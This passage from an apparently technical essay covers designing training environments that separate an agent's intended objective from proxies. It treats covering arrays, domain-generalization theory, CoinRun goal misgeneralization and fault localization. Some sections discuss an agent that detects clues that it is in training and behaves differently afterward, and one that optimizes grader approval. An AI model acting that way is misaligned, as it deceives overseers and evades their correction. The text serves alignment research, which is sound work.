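| Stays constant | every level is set by day | one that ignores coins at night | vary it |
| Follows a context factor | every cave has bats, and nowhere else does | one that ignores coins where there are bats but no cave | vary it separately |
| Follows the objective | a chime plays whenever the coin is on the ledge | one that follows the chime | change the generator |
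| Is part of the reward | the grader's approval | one that seeks approval | none among training environments |

### Omissions that a designer can repair

If the generator chooses the music at random for each level, 100 levels from each configuration will almost certainly include some with music and some without. The design then crosses music with everything else, although nobody planned it. Random choice gives less protection when a value is rare. If a bell rings in 1% of levels and the coin is on the ledge in half, an agent following the rule "get the coin, but go right if the bell rings" loses reward in only 0.5% of levels, which may be too few to change what it learns.

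Details set once per configuration are riskier. Suppose an artist builds the four rows of the smallest crossed design by hand and makes 50 two-way choices at random in each row. Each detail has a 1/16 chance of matching the coin's position in all four rows, so the chance that at least one does is 96%. With 20 rows, that chance falls to about 0.005%. The artist can avoid the problem completely by building each context once, copying it and moving only the coin, because a detail that is the same in both copies can't predict where the coin is.

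An agent can't learn anything from a factor that never changes in training, so the factor does no harm as long as it also stays constant afterward. But if all training takes place by day, an agent that gets the coin by day and runs right at night will still perform perfectly in training. Varying the time of day usually adds few rows to the covering array.

An unlisted factor is less of a problem if it always matches a listed one. If bats appear in every cave in training and nowhere else, "go right where there are bats" and "go right in caves" lead to the same action in every training level, so any row that refutes one refutes the other. The only proxies that escape are those that fail in levels with bats but no cave, or a cave but no bats. An unlisted factor can also depend on several listed ones. If the generator computes the time limit from three context factors, a rule about short time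 limits looks simple but may depend on all three, and a strength-2 array of contexts may not expose it.

The chime is worse because it tracks the objective. It plays in every row with the coin on the ledge, so no array of the other factors separates "go to the ledge when the chime plays" from "get the coin". Somebody has to change the generator so that the chime also plays at other times.

### Proxies that no environment can separate

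The rule "do whatever earns the highest reward" is scored as correct in every training level by definition. If the grader is always right, the rule earns the same reward as the intended objective. Adding levels where the grader is wrong makes things worse, because an agent following the rule then earns more than one that does what the designer wanted.

A designer can still rule out narrower versions of the proxy. If people tend to approve of confident wrong answers, basing the reward on an answer key penalizes pleasing them with such answers. A model could still learn to match the answer key for its own sake, which would matter only where the key and the truth differ. Better grading therefore brings the proxy closer to the objective but doesn't separate the two.

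The designer cannot vary whether the agent is in training, since that is true of every training level, but can vary the clues to it, as the fine-tuning example did with exam wording. A fixed policy can only react to what it observes, so if its observations in use were exactly like those in training, it would have to behave the same way. Real use nearly always differs somehow, for example in dates or task length. An agent that notices such a difference could pursue the objective in training and something else afterwards, and it would earn full reward in every environment the designer could have chosen.

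### When the reward is wrong in a few configurations

Random mistakes in the reward do limited damage. Suppose each level has two possible outcomes and the grader rewards the wrong one with probability η, independently each time. If a proxy chooses wrongly in a share f of levels, its average reward falls short of the objective's by

f × (1 − 2η)

With 5% random errors, the objective therefore keeps 90% of its advantage over every proxy.

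Errors that always occur in the same configuration are more serious because the agent can learn them. If one row of the 20-row crossed design always rewards the wrong place, an agent that gets every coin earns an average reward of 0.95, while an agent that goes to the rewarded place in that row earns 1. If training continues until the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, the agent can go for the coin in at most 40% of that row's levels. If the row makes up 12.5% of training instead of 5%, the limit falls to 16%.

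Methods that choose levels by regret have the same weakness. If a level's reward is wrong, an agent that correctly gets the coin there appears to have high regret, so the adversary would choose more levels like it. When the agent's regret in one row stays high, a person should check the reward before training continues.

Recent evidence suggests that rare errors can have large effects, at least when the other examples are ambiguous. In the crew-assignment experiment by Baines and colleagues, 2% of the examples favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. That was enough to turn GLM-4.5-Air away from the charter in most cases where profit and the charter conflicted. The 2% were included deliberately, but they were in effect wrong labels if the charter was the intended objective. A crossed design gives more protection because many other rows support the intended objective.

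Grading errors also tend to follow a pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, found that annotators favoured lists. A model can learn preferences like these, but it can't learn to predict random mistakes in new examples.

### Theory that needs no list

Researchers in domain generalization study how models trained on data from several sources perform on data from new ones. They ask how many environments a learner needs when nobody has named the misleading features. They use "environment" to mean a whole distribution of data, such as one hospital's patient records, rather than a single configuration.

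Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features. The invariant features have the same Gaussian distribution for a given label in every environment. The spurious features, which occupy d_s dimensions, are also Gaussian, but their means and covariances change between environments. The learner's input is a linear mixture of all the features, so the two kinds are not separated in advance. The learner has unlimited data from each environment, so only the number of environments matters.

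Standard training minimizes the average error across all environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Chen and colleagues prove that both methods can fail with as many as d_s environments.

For example, suppose two spurious features have equal, constant noise. For the label +1, their means are 3 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 3 in another. For the label −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature alone varies between the environments, but the mean of their sum is always 4 for +1 and −4 for −1, so the sum looks as stable as an invariant feature. In a new environment where the means for +1 are −3 and −1, a classifier that uses the sum will usually be wrong. A third training environment would show that the sum is not stable, unless its two means also added to 4. In general, keeping a weighted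 sum constant across E environments puts E conditions on the d_s weights, which usually have a solution when E is no larger than d_s.

For standard training, Chen and colleagues consider classifiers that do better in every training environment than is possible with the invariant features alone. Such a classifier is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means are reversed.

Chen and colleagues' own method, iterative feature matching, divides the environments into separate groups. With the first group, it finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances are the same throughout the group, and discards the rest. It then repeats this on the remaining combinations, using a new group each time. A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so each round can remove about half of the remaining spurious dimensions. Removing 1,024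 spurious dimensions therefore takes about ten rounds. Chen and colleagues summarize the number of environments needed as O(log d_s) for d_s spurious dimensions, although their notation for the size of each group omits further logarithmic factors.

In a test with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, the method was more accurate than the alternatives given the same number of environments. It didn't work directly on images of handwritten digits, because the matching step doesn't use labels and failed to extract useful features. Matching features at several layers of a network during ordinary training did help on these images.

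### Two different logarithms

The logarithm appears in both theories for a similar reason. A well-chosen row covers at least a fixed fraction of the combinations still missing from a covering array, and a round of feature matching removes a fixed fraction of the remaining spurious dimensions. Because the number left shrinks this way at each step, it reaches zero after a logarithmic number of steps.

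A covering array makes no assumption about probabilities, but it needs a list of factors and guarantees only properties of the data. Feature matching works without a list and guarantees something about what the learner learns, but it requires Gaussian features, linear mixing, covariances that vary randomly between environments, and a special training algorithm. A designer who trains an agent in the usual way can't rely on a logarithmic number of environments being enough, because in the same model standard training can fail with d_s environments.

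That failure isn't evidence against small crossed designs either. All 20 crossed rows, if pooled, form a single environment in which the context doesn't predict the coin's position. The proof about IRM assumes that the spurious features' means are linearly independent across environments, which rules out an environment where those means are zero.

Other methods need very different numbers of environments, even in closely related models. These are the figures for 126 spurious dimensions:

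| Method | Environments | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | at least 127 | the best classifier in each environment |
| ISR-Mean | 127 | average feature values |
| Calibration across environments | 253 | predicted and actual frequencies |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | covariances of the features |

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) presents the two ISR methods. ISR-Cov can work with two environments because, in the model, all the spurious features in an environment have the same amount of noise. If that amount differs between the two environments, subtracting one covariance table from the other cancels the invariant features' contribution and leaves only the spurious directions, which the method then removes. Chen and colleagues also found an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but they call it "extremely brittle".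 These counts depend so heavily on the assumptions that a designer can't use any of them to work out how many environments a real game needs.

Calibration is easier to use in practice. A classifier is calibrated if the events it predicts with 90% probability happen 90% of the time. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns patients a 90% probability of being ill, when 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. Because the same prediction means different things in the two hospitals, the classifier may be relying on something that varies between them. Wald and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian features, a linear classifier calibrated in more than 2 × d_s sufficiently varied environments must give every spurious feature zero weight.

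A designer could apply the same check to the reward estimates of an agent's critic. If the critic predicts 0.9 in two groups of levels but the agent earns 1.0 in one and 0.6 in the other, something that differs between the groups belongs on the list.

### When more environments don't help

In the coin game, the coin's position completely determines the right choice. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls such features fully informative and shows that even when features are fully informative, success in new environments can be impossible to guarantee.

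Suppose an agent should walk across narrow pits and jump over wide ones, and every training pit is either under 1 metre or over 3 metres wide. Rules that switch from walking to jumping at 1.5 metres and at 2.5 metres both fit the data, but they give different answers for a 2-metre pit. No algorithm can determine from the data which rule is right. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in linear classification, if there is a gap between the two classes in training and the invariant features can take new values later, every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment. Extra environments with the same gap don't help. The designer has to include pits near the true boundary, so the values chosen for the objective's own factors matter as well as their combinations.

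A related example concerns a spurious factor. Let the coin's position be 0 at the right-hand end and 1 on the ledge, and let brightness be 0 or 1 in training. An agent goes to the ledge if

3 × coin + brightness ≥ 2

This rule is right for all four combinations, so it earns full reward in every environment made from them, however many there are and in whatever proportions. If brightness later rises to 3, the agent goes to the ledge even when the coin is at the right-hand end.

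Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, standard training and IRM both succeed if every combination of feature values in new environments also occurred in training. They succeed even if the classifier gives some weight to the spurious features. Both methods fail if the spurious features can take new values. A factor that was constant in training is the extreme case, because any other value is new.

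One proposed remedy is an information bottleneck, a penalty on representations that carry more information than the task requires. In the brightness example, the penalty favours using the coin alone. On a test problem with three environments, adding it to standard training reduced the error rate from 42% to zero, compared with 45% for IRM alone.

The penalty can also favour a proxy. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label is the exclusive-or of two features with some noise, and a single spurious feature predicts it better in training. The penalty selects the spurious feature because it carries less information than the two correct ones together. Requiring invariance across environments would rule that feature out, so they combine this requirement with the penalty. A designer who uses the penalty alone relies on the objective being simpler than its proxies.

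### How to find a missing factor

The agent's failures are a good place to start looking for an unlisted proxy. As in the proposed 12-factor study, if the agent succeeds on some levels of a configuration and fails on others, an unlisted factor is probably responsible. Ten attempts at each level are usually enough to rule out chance.

A program can record many properties of each level, such as distances, colours and the number of enemies, and look for the ones shared by levels where the agent failed and absent from levels where it succeeded. If the program checks 1,000 irrelevant properties at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 will seem to matter by chance. The designer should therefore test the leading candidates by building pairs of levels that differ in only one property.

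Looking inside the network can also suggest factors to add. In CoinRun, the critic's value estimates were high near the end wall, so the wall was an obvious thing to move.

Some of the test levels should come from a different generator, ideally one that somebody else wrote. The original generator will also play its chime with every ledge coin in new levels, so testing on those levels can't reveal that the agent follows the chime.

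Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to resolve this kind of ambiguity in *CoinRun* without a list of factors. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it explore, without reward, 50 levels with the coin elsewhere. An algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two guesses about what was rewarded: reaching the coin and reaching the end. A person picked the right one from two pictures, and the agent trained further on its own estimate of that reward.

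| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both guesses | 65.4% |
| Pursues the guess that a person chose | 71.7% |

One choice by a person therefore added about six percentage points, although the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The company Aligned AI keeps the algorithm proprietary, so others can't easily check how far the method extends. The method also needs new levels in which the two guesses lead to different behaviour. It can't separate the objective from pleasing the grader, because the person's choice is itself a grade.

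### Which combination is responsible?

Once the candidates have names, the designer can treat them as factors and test the trained agent on an array. Failures on a covering array generally don't reveal which combination caused them, as in the shopping app that Jin and colleagues describe. In a locating array, each combination of t values appears in a different set of rows, so if only one combination is faulty, the set of failing rows identifies it.

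*Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver* (Konishi, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2019) compares the two kinds of array for a printer with four two-valued settings. The same arrays work for a game. Suppose the candidates are a ladder (absent or present), music (off or on), the time (day or night) and the ground (grass or ice), and the coin is on the ledge in every test. The agent has a hidden flaw that makes it run past the coin when music plays at night.

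The five rows of the covering array are 0000, 0011, 0110, 1010 and 1101. The agent fails only in 0110, where music plays at night on grass with no ladder. That row contains six pairs of values, and three of them also appear in rows where the agent succeeds. The other three could still explain the failure: music without a ladder, music at night, and music on grass.

The locating array has seven rows:

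| Row | Ladder | Music | Time | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent | off | day | grass | gets the coin |
| 2 | absent | off | night | ice | gets the coin |
| 3 | absent | on | day | ice | gets the coin |
| 4 | absent | on | night | grass | runs past |
| 5 | present | off | night | grass | gets the coin |
| 6 | present | on | day | grass | gets the coin |
| 7 | present | on | night | ice | runs past |

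Music at night is the only pair that appears in rows 4 and 7 and nowhere else, so it must be the cause if a single pair is responsible.

A designer who has already run the five-row array can get the same answer by choosing each further test based on the results so far. Configuration 1111 contains music at night but neither of the other two suspects. If the agent fails there, the search ends after six tests. If it succeeds, a seventh test distinguishes between the remaining two suspects.

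Locating arrays are larger than covering arrays. For pairs among ten two-valued factors, Konishi and colleagues prove that the smallest locating array has 11 rows, compared with six for a covering array. For 23 factors, the smallest locating array they found has 19 rows, while eight are enough for a covering array. The extra rows matter little if a program can build and run a test level in seconds.

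Bayesian fault localization makes use of failures from any set of tests. Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024), in *BayesFLo*, give each single value a prior probability of causing a failure and multiply these to get the prior for a combination. Larger combinations therefore start out less likely. A combination that appears in a passing test drops to zero, and one that no test includes keeps its prior. For a suspect with prior p, the updated probability is

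p / P(E)

where E is the event that each failed test containing the suspect has at least one cause among the remaining suspects.

In the five-row example, suppose each single value has a prior of 10%. Pairs then have a prior of 1%, triples 0.1%, and all four values together 0.01%. The failed row leaves three pairs, four triples and the full combination as possible causes. Under these priors, the chance that at least one of them is a cause is 3.37%. Given the failure, each pair has a probability of about 30%, and each triple about 3%. If the designer doubles the prior for night, perhaps because a programmer added it recently, the probability for music at night rises to 43% and the other two pairs fall to 22%.

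The approach is most useful when many possible causes remain. Ji and colleagues ran 19 tests covering all pairs of the 12 inputs to the aircraft collision-avoidance module. Two tests failed, which left eight pairs and 141 triples as possible causes. The true cause was a triple, and two existing methods ranked it first among the triples. But those methods examine combinations in order of size, so an engineer would have had to rule out all eight pairs before reaching it. Probabilities put pairs and triples on a common scale, so they can be ranked together.

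*MaLT*, by Ji, Mak and colleagues, describes an additional step, still under development at the time, that chooses the next test by how much it should reduce the expected penalty for wrong conclusions. Missing a true cause carries a higher penalty than suspecting a combination that is not a cause.

BayesFLo assumes that a configuration always gives the same result, but a trained agent's results may vary. The designer can test each row on many levels and count the row as failed if the agent competently runs past the coin in most of them. Clearly mixed results within a row again suggest that a factor is missing from the list.
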